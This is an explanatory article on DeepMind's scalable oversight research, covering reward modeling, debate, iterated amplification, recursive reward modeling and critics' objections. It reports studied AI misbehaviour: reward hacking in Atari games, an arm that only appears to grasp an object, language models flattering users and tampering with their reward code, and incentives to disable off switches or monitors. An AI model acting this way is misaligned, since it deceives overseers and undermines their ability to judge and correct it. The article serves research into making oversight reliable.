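# DeepMind's research on AI oversight, from recursive reward modeling to amplified oversight

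## Why supervision gets harder as AI systems improve

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that tries to keep human supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. Developers train most modern AI systems partly on human judgments. People rate some of a system's outputs as better than others, and training makes the system more likely to produce outputs like the ones they preferred. This works only if the ratings are accurate. When an output is too long, technical or clever for a person to assess, the ratings no longer reflect its quality, but training still reinforces whatever people rated highly.

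DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, has published on this problem since 2018. Its first paper on the subject, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, proposed that AI systems should help people evaluate other, more capable AI systems. In its 2025 safety plan, DeepMind calls the aim "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help produce feedback as good as a person would give if they understood the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. Both documents draw on a few ideas from 2017 and 2018, most of them from OpenAI.

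### Rewards, reward models and human preferences

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, the agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that turns what it has seen so far into its next action) to increase the total reward. In an Atari game the score can serve as the reward, but most useful jobs have no score. Nobody knows how to write a formula that identifies a well-scrambled egg from a robot's sensor readings, though most people can recognize one.

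Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint experiment of OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the missing formula with people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment and trains to maximize a predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one or declares a tie.
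3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices and supplies the predicted reward for step 1.

The reward model never sees a true score. It gives every moment of a clip a number, and the numbers add up to a total, R. The method assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

A person is equally likely to choose either clip if their totals are equal, and has about a 73% chance of choosing clip A if it leads by one point. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the gap between two players' points to predict who wins.

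Human time is scarce, and the reward model reduces how much of it training requires. Raters in the experiment gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. *Learning through human feedback*, by Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments. Developers later applied the same method to chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

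### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

A reward model estimates what people want, and an agent that trains against it long enough tends to find where the estimate is wrong. Leike and colleagues saw this in the game of Pong. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model overestimated the reward in situations nobody had judged. The agent settled into hitting the ball back and forth, which earned more predicted reward than winning the point.

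Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the given reward in a way its designers did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples when they published *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, engineers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. In another, from the 2017 preference experiments, an agent had to grasp an object while a person judged it through a camera. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The Lego failure came from a bad reward formula, but the grasping task relied on a person's judgment instead of a formula, and training reinforced that person's mistake.

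Better algorithms make the problem worse. If a reward is slightly wrong, a weak learner may never find the loophole, and so may behave more as the designer intended than a strong learner that finds it.

Even correct feedback can teach an AI system the wrong goal. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order. During training, it shared the environment with an expert that visited them in the correct order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent followed it while its reward went negative. Every reward in training had been accurate, but the agent had learned to follow the other player, which earns the same rewards as visiting the spheres in the right order as long as the other player is right.

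This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training, even though the training feedback was correct. It differs from incompetence because the agent still navigated perfectly well. It can also combine with specification gaming. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites language models trained in settings that allowed minor gaming, such as flattering the user. Some of them occasionally went on to tamper with the code of their own reward function.

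This difference limits what oversight can fix. Better judging can correct wrong feedback, but in the sphere task all the feedback was correct. DeepMind's 2025 plan therefore uses amplified oversight against specification gaming and other methods, mainly a wider range of training situations, against goal misgeneralization. However, the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization also lists recursive evaluation, in which AI systems help people evaluate, among the possible remedies.

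### When nobody can grade the work

Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI system that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check whether one such contract does what the client asked, and the 2017 preference experiment needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons per task. Raters who cannot assess the substance will judge by something easier to assess. Shah and colleagues suspect that tired or overtaxed raters default to preferring longer outputs, and that the reward model then learns this preference and the AI system exploits it.

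Their other example is from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo's move 37 was one that no human expert would have recommended, and it proved pivotal. If the program had been trained on human ratings, the raters would quite likely have preferred a conventional move, and the reward model would have steered the program away from that move. AlphaGo didn't need raters because the rules of Go determine who wins, but no comparable rules determine whether a contract is good.

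*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the term "beyond human scale" for tasks that a single person can neither perform nor judge an attempt at. Sometimes the outcome eventually shows whether an attempt was good, as when the effects of an economic policy appear after several years, but that is much too slow for training.

AI can help with the problem in the contract example, because confirming a flaw takes far less work than finding one. If a second AI system points to a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, a lawyer can quickly decide whether the complaint holds. In 2018, OpenAI researchers proposed two procedures that build on this general kind of AI help.

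### Iterated amplification

The proposal by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei alternates between boosting a human expert with AI help and training a new model on what the boosted expert produces:

1. The expert receives a hard question and breaks it into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The expert combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
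4. The model trains to give that final answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
5. The cycle starts again with the improved model as the helper.

At first the model answers at random, so the expert is effectively working alone. The model learns the simple answers the expert can give unaided. The expert then uses those answers to handle slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn. The expert with the model's help stays modestly ahead of the model alone, and the model continues to be trained to match that combined performance. If asked for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, the expert might split the question until each piece concerns an isolated fact, without ever reading the whole document. If all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of copies of the expert.

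The evidence for this was slight. The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. The whole scheme depends on people being able to break up interesting real-world tasks, and the paper concedes that the experiments don't show whether they can.

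### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set the AI systems against each other instead:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most true and useful things.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both train to win.

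Suppose two agents debate where a traveler should go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides at every step and needs to be right only at the end, when neither agent can say anything more that would change the judge's mind. An agent that switches its answer to Hawaii partway through loses because it has conceded that its first answer was wrong. After training, developers can skip the debate and use an agent's opening answer.

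Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". "AI Safety via Debate" treats this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. In the paper's small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

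### P, NP and PSPACE

The stronger argument for debate came from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. A computation takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists roughly treat polynomial time as feasible, whereas a computation whose steps grow exponentially, such as 2ⁿ, soon becomes too long for any computer to finish.

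P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as sorting a list of names. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard the solution was to find. A large sudoku may take a long time to fill in, but checking the finished grid is quick. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. A typical example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of alternating moves with a cap on its length. Each class contains the one before it. Most experts believe that each is also strictly larger than the one before, though nobody has proved it.

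Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time program that outputs true or false, and asked which questions it could answer with different kinds of help.

| How the judge works | What H has to settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | H(q) | P |
| Checks one AI's solution x | Is there an x that makes H(q, x) true? | NP |
| Hears a claim x and a reply y | Is there an x that survives every reply y? | Σ₂P, two steps up from P |
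| Hears a debate of polynomial length | Is there an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on? | PSPACE |

RLHF is in the second row because the rater has to judge the output without help. The theorem concerns the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that perfect play in a debate of polynomial length yields the correct answer. The proof takes two lines because a standard result shows that every PSPACE problem has the alternating form in the table, and the debaters' turns follow that form.

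Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are among 2²⁰ numbers (roughly a million), and how many are in each half of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If they do but the total is false, at least one of the counts must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After twenty rounds, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge can settle a claim about a million numbers with twenty additions and one test. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

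The judge in this example sees only one path through a very large tree of possible debates. With ten plausible replies to each statement, a debate of ten statements could run in ten billion ways. A randomly chosen path would provide almost no evidence, but the debaters choose each statement to help them win. If the tree contains a refutation of Alice's claim, a Bob who plays perfectly will steer toward it, so if he fails to win, no such refutation exists. Amateurs rely on the same reasoning when they watch two Go professionals play one game and conclude that the winner is probably stronger.

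The theorem assumes a judge who never makes mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results only as analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later pointed out that the honest debater in the original framework may have to simulate an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer.

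### DeepMind's work on the problem, by date

- November 2018: recursive reward modeling, a plan to train agents that help people evaluate the next, more capable agent.
- 2022: experiments with human feedback on language models, namely GopherCite, Sparrow and a study of feedback on reasoning steps.
- November 2023: doubly efficient debate, a theory in which the honest side needs only polynomial computation.
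- July 2024: tests of debate with weaker language models as judges.
- From 2024: studies of human raters who work with AI assistance.
- January 2025: MONA, a training method that limits what the AI optimizes and leaves the overseer as strong or weak as before.
- April 2025: the amplified oversight part of DeepMind's safety plan.
- June 2025: prover-estimator debate, a protocol against false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate.

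## Recursive reward modeling, the 2018 proposal

In November 2018, Jan Leike and five co-authors at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling, a method for training agents. Iterated amplification and debate mostly concerned AI systems that answer questions, whereas agents act over many steps and might do anything from answering email to running a business. In recursive reward modeling, the user trains an agent with a reward model, uses that agent to help judge a more capable one, and then repeats the step.

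### Aligning one agent with one user

Leike and colleagues set out to solve what they call the agent alignment problem, or how to build agents that do what their user intends. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies no reward, so the user tells the agent what they want through a separate channel, for example by demonstrating the task or comparing clips of the agent's behavior. Any policy that behaves as the user intended counts as a solution.

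A badly chosen reward can give an agent an unintended incentive to disable its off switch, shut down the systems that monitor it, or cause damage that the reward ignores. Leike and his co-authors wanted to solve these problems together. A reward function that captured the user's intentions would penalize all of these behaviors, because the user would object to them.

Such a reward function must exist if good behavior is possible. One example is a function that rewards the agent only while its record of actions and observations contains none of these problems. An agent that maximizes this reward will behave well. The argument does not show whether a neural network can learn such a function from a realistic number of human judgments, and most of the 2018 paper is about that question.

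The proposal covers one agent and one user. Leike and his co-authors set aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different users' preferences, and when an agent should disobey. They call these questions the "preference payload" and consider them important, but argue that the technical method would work the same way whatever the answers are.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" called for a solution to the agent alignment problem that is scalable, economical and pragmatic. A scalable method keeps working when agents outperform people across many domains. An economical one adds little cost and reduces performance little, because developers would otherwise have a reason to build unaligned agents. A pragmatic one doesn't have to solve every safety problem, just as physicists understand physics well enough to build GPS satellites but haven't unified gravity with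 the other forces. It would be enough to say with confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what someone else wants, and machine learning already handles concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. Some intentions may have no precise definition, in which case learning them is the only option. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that learned models fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them, but they don't think this contradicts the assumption.

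The second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, people who can't do a backflip can still recognize one. "Easier" could mean that evaluation takes less labor or fewer insights, or it could have its formal meaning in complexity theory.

The assumption that checking a result is easier than producing it fails for some tasks. If an agent answers a hard question with a bare "yes", the user may have to redo all the work to check it. Leike and his co-authors reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to come up with. Leike gave moral philosophy as a harder case in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). A user can judge whether a book on ethics is novel or interesting, but has little hard evidence for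 judging whether it is right.

If the second assumption holds, people can train agents to do things they couldn't do themselves. The user judges only the outcome, and the agent has to work out which of its many actions led to it. Other methods, such as myopic reinforcement learning, leave that work to the user. A myopic agent maximizes only its immediate reward, so the user has to know which actions will turn out well later. Leike and his co-authors thought myopic training might make agents safer, because many of the unwanted incentives involve rewards that come several steps later, but they expected it to limit the agent's ingenuity and performance. DeepMind returned to this trade-off in 2025 with MONA.

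### The recursion, step by step

Ordinary reward modeling stops working when people can't judge the outcome. The outcome may be too technical, like raw machine code, or too complex, like a corporate computer network. It may also take too long to appear, like the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. Recursive reward modeling gives the user help with the judging:

1. The user trains a first agent, A₁, with ordinary reward modeling on a task they can judge alone.
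2. The user chooses a harder task for a second agent, A₂.
3. A₁ helps the user evaluate what A₂ does. It might summarize a long output, look up relevant facts or solve a subproblem.
4. The user's judgments train a reward model, which in turn trains A₂.
5. A₂ then helps the user evaluate A₃. In general, agent A₍ₖ₋₁₎ helps evaluate agent Aₖ.

The helper's task has to be narrower and simpler than that of the agent it helps evaluate. Otherwise, training the helper would be as difficult as the original problem. Leike and colleagues describe training the agents one after another because this is easier to follow. In practice, they expected the agents to be trained together, perhaps as copies of one model in different roles.

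One example in the 2018 proposal is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. The user would have to read the whole book to judge each attempt, which is far too slow for training. Helper agents could summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job covers one aspect of the book and requires writing much less text than the novel. Most educated people could do these jobs, so the user can train the helpers with ordinary reward modeling.

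Another example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Peer reviewers routinely assess papers they lack the expertise or brilliance to write. In the conference slides *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) turns the review into a checklist for helpers, who report whether the paper is well written, whether it is novel and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. The user bases an overall verdict on their reports.

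The method also resembles a company in which managers only have to evaluate the people who report to them and adjust their salaries. Other teams help with these evaluations, and the managers' superiors judge them by their teams' results, all the way up to the CEO. The user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate, and instructs the CEO. If everyone is competent, the company can do work that no single person could do or even assess quickly. But the people at the top depend on what others tell them, and with each level of the recursion, the user likewise does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to agents they have come to trust.

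In the 2019 interview, Leike explained how he would build such a hierarchy for an agent that designs computer chips. Even an expert can't follow the complete design, but the user can list what matters, such as the chip's speed and how hot it gets. Each item becomes a task for a helper. If the helper's report on heat is also hard to judge, the user divides that evaluation too, and continues until a person can judge every remaining task directly. Training starts with these simplest tasks and works upward. Consulting the whole hierarchy of helpers and humans about every action would be too slow, so a single model learns to predict the resulting evaluation, and its predictions serve as the main agent's reward.

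The list has to be complete. If it leaves out the chip's manufacturing cost, the reward won't discourage designs that are too expensive to make. Leike and his co-authors suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for omissions. In the interview, Leike said he expected human experts to write these lists at first, and he thought this would be enough for many tasks with three to five levels of helpers. He thought agents that propose their own lists were very far in the future.

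Recursive reward modeling is a form of iterated amplification, but the user divides only the evaluation, whereas the expert in the amplification experiments divided the question itself. The chip-designing agent can therefore design the chip by any method.

### A plan and its largest weakness

The 2018 paper uses the complexity analogy from debate to estimate what the recursion could achieve. Leike gave the clearest example in a comment on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a forum post announcing the paper. One agent, the planner, proposes a plan x. A second agent, the critic, names the plan's largest weakness y. The user decides whether y is a weakness and how serious it is, then accepts or rejects the plan.

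Write φ(x, y) for "plan x passes in spite of objection y". The planner wins if φ(x, y) is true, and the critic wins if it is false. The planner therefore needs the following to be true:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

In words, there is a plan x that passes for every objection y. The quantifiers ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every") alternate because the two agents want opposite results.

Ordinary reward modeling has no critic, so the formula shortens to ∃x φ(x), meaning there is a plan the user approves without help. If the user can check plans quickly, this corresponds to the class NP.

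The formula also shows why the critic's task is simpler than the planner's. The critic acts after the plan is fixed, so it only has to find one objection that defeats that plan, while the planner has to find a plan that survives every objection. Each level of the recursion adds another quantifier. For example, if the objection is too technical for the user, a third agent could help evaluate it by offering a rebuttal z, and the formula becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z).

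Based on the analogy, Leike and colleagues take the common belief that P and NP differ as support for the assumption that evaluation is often easier than doing the task. They also note that mathematicians can write almost any statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, which suggests to them that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

The first conclusion applies only to problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are quick to check, so a difference between P and NP wouldn't show that novels or chip designs are easy to check. The second conclusion assumes that the agents play well. In a comment on Vika's post, Christiano called the analogy loose because real agents don't find the best possible action at each step. A critic that overlooks the decisive objection lets a bad plan through, even if the formula is false.

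### Whether errors accumulate

The argument that the whole hierarchy is aligned resembles a proof by induction. The user can judge A₁ directly, so A₁ is aligned. If an aligned helper is enough to train the next agent to be aligned, then so are A₂, A₃, and every later agent. But A₁'s mistakes affect the judgments that train A₂, and A₂'s mistakes then affect the training of A₃. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether these errors grow or training can correct them.

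A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose 2% of judgments go wrong for a new reason at each level. In one case, every earlier error also persists, while in the other, each level catches half the errors it inherits.

| Levels | Share of wrong judgments if errors persist | Share if each level halves inherited errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% |
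| 5 | 10% | 4% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |

If each level adds a 2% error and errors persist, about 82% of judgments are correct after ten levels (0.98¹⁰). If each level also halves the error from the previous level, the total error stops growing near 4%, because half of 4% plus the new 2% is 4% again.

Reinforcement learning pushes an agent toward errors in its reward model, because the agent gets more reward wherever the model scores it too highly. The calculation treats errors as accidental and leaves out this pressure, which could make an inherited error larger. If each level multiplied that error by 1.5 instead of halving it, about a quarter of judgments would be wrong after five levels.

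To reduce errors, the 2018 paper mentions using several agents instead of one and training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. A year later, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that his team hadn't done much work on the question. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models each step as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. The paper derives the best number of steps from the parameters of the game, so that number depends on the task.

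*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, raises the more fundamental objection that no chain of AI supervisors can guarantee alignment. One reason it gives is that a supervisor from a strictly weaker class than the system it checks can inspect only a limited part of that system's behavior. If this is right, the induction argument could not prove safety. The objection matters less for the pragmatic goal of building systems that are more aligned than current ones.

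### Five challenges and the proposed remedies

Each level of the recursion relies on ordinary reward modeling. Leike and colleagues list five problems that could prevent it from working on harder tasks, and ten approaches that might help. The table gives the main ones.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Learning the right reward takes more judgments than developers can afford | Existing human data, uncertainty estimates |
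| Feedback distribution | The reward model is unreliable in situations unlike its training data | Online feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates |
| Reward hacking | The agent exploits loopholes in the reward | Online feedback, adversarial training, planning with a model of the environment |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Some mistakes are too costly to make even once | Off-policy feedback, side-constraints, planning with a model of the environment |
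| Reward-result gap | The reward is right, but the agent's behavior isn't | Adversarial training, uncertainty estimates |

Films and books contain a lot of information about what people want, but most of it has no labels that a reward model could learn from. Leike and his co-authors estimated that annotating every feature-length film in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost around $50 million. Uncertainty estimates would reduce the number of human judgments needed, because people would judge only the cases where the reward model was uncertain. An agent could also defer to a person or choose a cautious action when it was uncertain.

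With online feedback, people keep judging the agent's behavior while it trains, so they can correct the reward model whenever the agent reaches a new kind of situation or starts to exploit a loophole. In adversarial training, other agents search for weaknesses in the reward model before the agent exploits them, and the user adds what they find to the training data. This could require many more judgments than developers can collect.

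The paper separates two kinds of reward hacking. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. Leike and his co-authors describe this as possibly "the greatest weakness of reward modeling". In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, such as the user's feedback, the reward model's code or the memory that stores the score. For example, players of *Super Mario World* have found a way to run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could do the same to raise its own score. A more accurate reward model helps prevent gaming, while preventing tampering calls for more secure software and hardware.

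A cooking robot must never use poisonous ingredients, so it can't learn to avoid them by trying them. Off-policy feedback would let the user judge situations the agent has never visited, perhaps by describing them in words, as people learn about dangers from stories. An agent that plans with a model of its environment could then predict a bad outcome and avoid it. Such an agent also has no incentive to tamper with its reward if it judges possible futures by its current reward model, because rewriting its score would not make a future rate higher under that model.

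Side-constraints block dangerous actions outright. This is safer than a large penalty, which a bigger reward later could outweigh. However, someone has to know which actions are dangerous, and in a complex domain that person may need help from other agents, which the user could train with recursive reward modeling.

The reward-result gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward the agent's behavior suggests it is pursuing. An agent may fall short of a correct reward because it explored too little or training stalled. The agent in the 2022 colored-sphere experiment, which followed the other player despite correct rewards, also showed this gap.

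### Evidence from Atari games

Most of the paper's experimental evidence comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Each agent first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. Human contractors made the comparisons in some runs, but in most, a program that knew the real score made them, which allowed many more experiments.

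The method's agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and performed better than people in two, Pong and Enduro. The researchers then froze the reward model from their best run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. None of the new agents did significantly better than the originals, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The reward model's predictions rose during training while the real score collapsed.

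Leike described the loophole in Hero to the Future of Life Institute. The player earns points by shooting spiders. The agent learned to stand close to a spider, start firing and turn around so that the shot went the other way. The reward model gave it credit for a hit that seemed about to happen, and because the spider survived, the agent could repeat the move.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking, much like the Pong failure in the 2017 preference experiments, only when the feedback was frozen. When comparisons continued during training, the reward model learned to stop rewarding such tricks. This is good evidence for online feedback in Atari, where anyone watching can see that the shot missed. Recursive reward modeling is meant for tasks where the user needs help to see such failures, so the quality of online feedback is limited by the quality of the helpers at that level.

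The researchers also compared the learned reward with the real score. In the plots that Leike and colleagues reproduce, which add up rewards over 1,000 steps, the two matched well in games such as Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, but poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

Hero is therefore both a game with a good match and one where agents exploited the frozen reward model. The plots tested the reward model on the behavior of an agent that had already trained successfully, but a new agent may do things the first one never did and find loopholes that the test missed. Ibarz and colleagues also found that learned rewards were less accurate over short periods, which an agent can exploit in games where it gains from badly timed rewards.

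Human judgments caused further problems in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, where reward models that learned from people failed to match the real score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge penalized the agent for dying, which doesn't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Judges also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. These failures matter for the first assumption because the reward model learned from what the judges rewarded, which didn't always achieve the goal.

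### Open questions and safety certificates

These experiments tested reward modeling without recursion. At the end of 2019, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the recursive part was "only in the idea stage". A good test needed a task that people couldn't judge directly but that agents at the time could learn, and few tasks met both conditions. He suggested chess as an artificial test, in which a helper that colors the squares under attack could let a novice judge whether a position is checkmate. But machines already played chess well, so the result wouldn't impress anyone, and he thought simpler experiments could show how errors affect training.

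Later evidence on a single level of AI help comes from *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a conference talk in which Leike (2024) described experiments from his time at OpenAI with a model that points out bugs in code. The model became better at finding bugs that people had inserted on purpose. The more important test was whether it helped people tell correct programs from faulty ones. People with its help did slightly better on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

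The 2018 paper sets out the research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can scale. Leike and colleagues write that nobody should read it as a plan that will produce aligned agents if followed.

Even if the research succeeded, developers would still need to show that a particular agent was safe. Leike and his co-authors proposed safety certificates, evidence that could convince a third party to trust a system. A certificate might be the system's score on a secret test held by an outside organization, evidence about how the system works internally, or a formal proof that a computer can check. Developers could use certificates to show that they comply with regulations, and Leike and his co-authors hoped certificates would also reduce competitive pressure between developers.

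Reward modeling might make this evidence easier to produce because the agent's goal is in a separate model. Developers can test the reward model on human judgments left out of its training, though the Hero result shows that such a test can miss a serious loophole. They could also split the agent into one part that writes a readable plan and another that carries it out, so that a person can approve the plan first.

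A formal proof would have to show that the agent meets some specification. If that specification is a learned model, the proof is only as reliable as the model, and training an agent to be easier to verify could teach it to exploit gaps in the specification. Leike and his co-authors suggest continually updating the learned specification with human feedback, as in the Atari experiments.

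## Early objections to recursive reward modeling and the authors' replies

The first objections appeared in November 2018, in the comments under Vika's forum post announcing the paper, where Leike answered several of them. He discussed the method's weaknesses in 2019, and Evan Hubinger compared it with ten alternatives in 2020. When Leike returned to the subject in 2022, he expected less of the method than he had before.

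### Whether the proposal was new

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about AI alignment, asked whether the agenda was a subset of Paul Christiano's. An earlier post by Christiano had proposed applying reward modeling recursively. Dai was glad that Christiano's agenda might get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind probably wouldn't develop a separate approach that might succeed if Christiano's failed.

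Leike replied that he wasn't entirely sure. While working on the proposal, he and his co-authors had taken amplification to mean training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning, which is quite different from training an agent on a learned reward. If the term was broader, he thought it covered debate, recursive reward modeling and even AlphaGo, and he couldn't see what it excluded.

Christiano described iterated amplification as a general framework that alternates between making an agent more capable and training a faster agent on the result. The final agent should be aligned if both steps preserve alignment and the more capable agent is always smart enough to train the next one. Christiano said recursive reward modeling fits this framework, but he understood that DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. Debate doesn't obviously fit, though he and Geoffrey Irving expected debate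 and amplification to either both work or both fail.

This settles who deserves credit, but it also supports Dai's worry. If debate and amplification succeed or fail together, and recursive reward modeling is a form of amplification, then funding all three does very little to spread the risk.

Leike saw DeepMind's focus on agents as one difference from OpenAI's work. Leike (2022) added in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that imitating an expert doesn't take advantage of evaluation being easier than doing the task. Reward modeling might therefore work on some tasks where imitation fails. However, both methods depend on people being able to split a difficult question or evaluation into easier parts.

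### When the user's own judgment fails

Dai's other objection was that the user may not be a safe judge. People's judgment is known to be sound only in a narrow range of circumstances, and a very intelligent AI system that heavily changes the user's surroundings to earn reward could quickly take the user outside that range. Dai noted that this could count as reward hacking, but the paper's discussion of reward hacking doesn't mention it.

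Leike called the problem "obviously important". Developers need to be confident that the person giving feedback is aligned, or at least notices when their judgment is unreliable and asks for help. He said DeepMind was thinking about the problem, but the paper covered only one agent and one user because he and his co-authors thought this case was the hardest technical part.

Dai did not think the problem could be divided this way. He imagined a user that is itself an AI system and has learned only part of a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. Its scores are sensible in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it sometimes answers "I don't know" and sometimes gives an essentially random score. Another agent tries to help by maximizing these scores and ends up in unfamiliar situations. This agent would count as aligned under a definition that ignores the user's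 failings, and Dai thought many people would find that unacceptable.

A strong optimizer is likely to end up in unfamiliar situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that familiar situations score between 0 and 10, while unfamiliar ones get random scores between −100 and 100. The average unfamiliar situation scores worse than the average familiar one, but almost all the highest scores are in unfamiliar situations.

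Leike's reply works as a reason to study the simpler problem first. Dai suggested this reading himself, and asked researchers who take this approach to say clearly what remains unsolved. But in his reply Leike doesn't define what it means to align an agent with a user who makes mistakes. The remedies he and his colleagues propose don't fill this gap. For instance, an agent could defer to a person when its reward model is uncertain, but in Dai's example the person is unreliable too. Helper agents could supply missing facts, but they also learned from that person's judgments.

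### Where the alternating quantifiers come from

An anonymous reader questioned the analogy between recursive reward modeling and formulas that alternate "there is" and "for every". An agent might work out 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 by delegating 1 + 2 and 3 + 4, then adding the results. The reader saw nothing in this that corresponded to "for every".

Leike answered that the example describes imitating expert reasoning, whereas recursive reward modeling splits up only the evaluation. The alternation comes from the planner and the critic, which have opposite objectives. The reader said this cleared things up.

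The explanation fits helpers that act as critics better than it fits the other helpers in the 2018 proposal. A helper that summarizes a novel's plot earns reward for a good summary, whether or not the user rejects the novel. Taken literally, the formula would require the novel to win the user's approval no matter what summary the user received, even a false one.

Christiano's version of the analogy doesn't need an opponent. Finding the action that scores highest on an arbitrary reward function is about as hard as the hardest problems in NP. If computing the reward also involves solving NP problems, the search moves up one class, to Σ₂P, and each further level of help moves it up another class. This version treats the helper as part of how the reward is computed, which fits the plot summary example better, though Christiano called the analogy loose.

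### What the evaluation leaves out

Leike and colleagues had themselves warned that the new agent might optimize any unchecked aspect of the outcome in an arbitrary direction. They suggested using a critic to look for omissions, and using eventual real-world results to judge how the user divided up the evaluation.

Real-world results could reveal omissions that nobody thought of, but only after the agent has acted. That may be too late for tasks with slow effects, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

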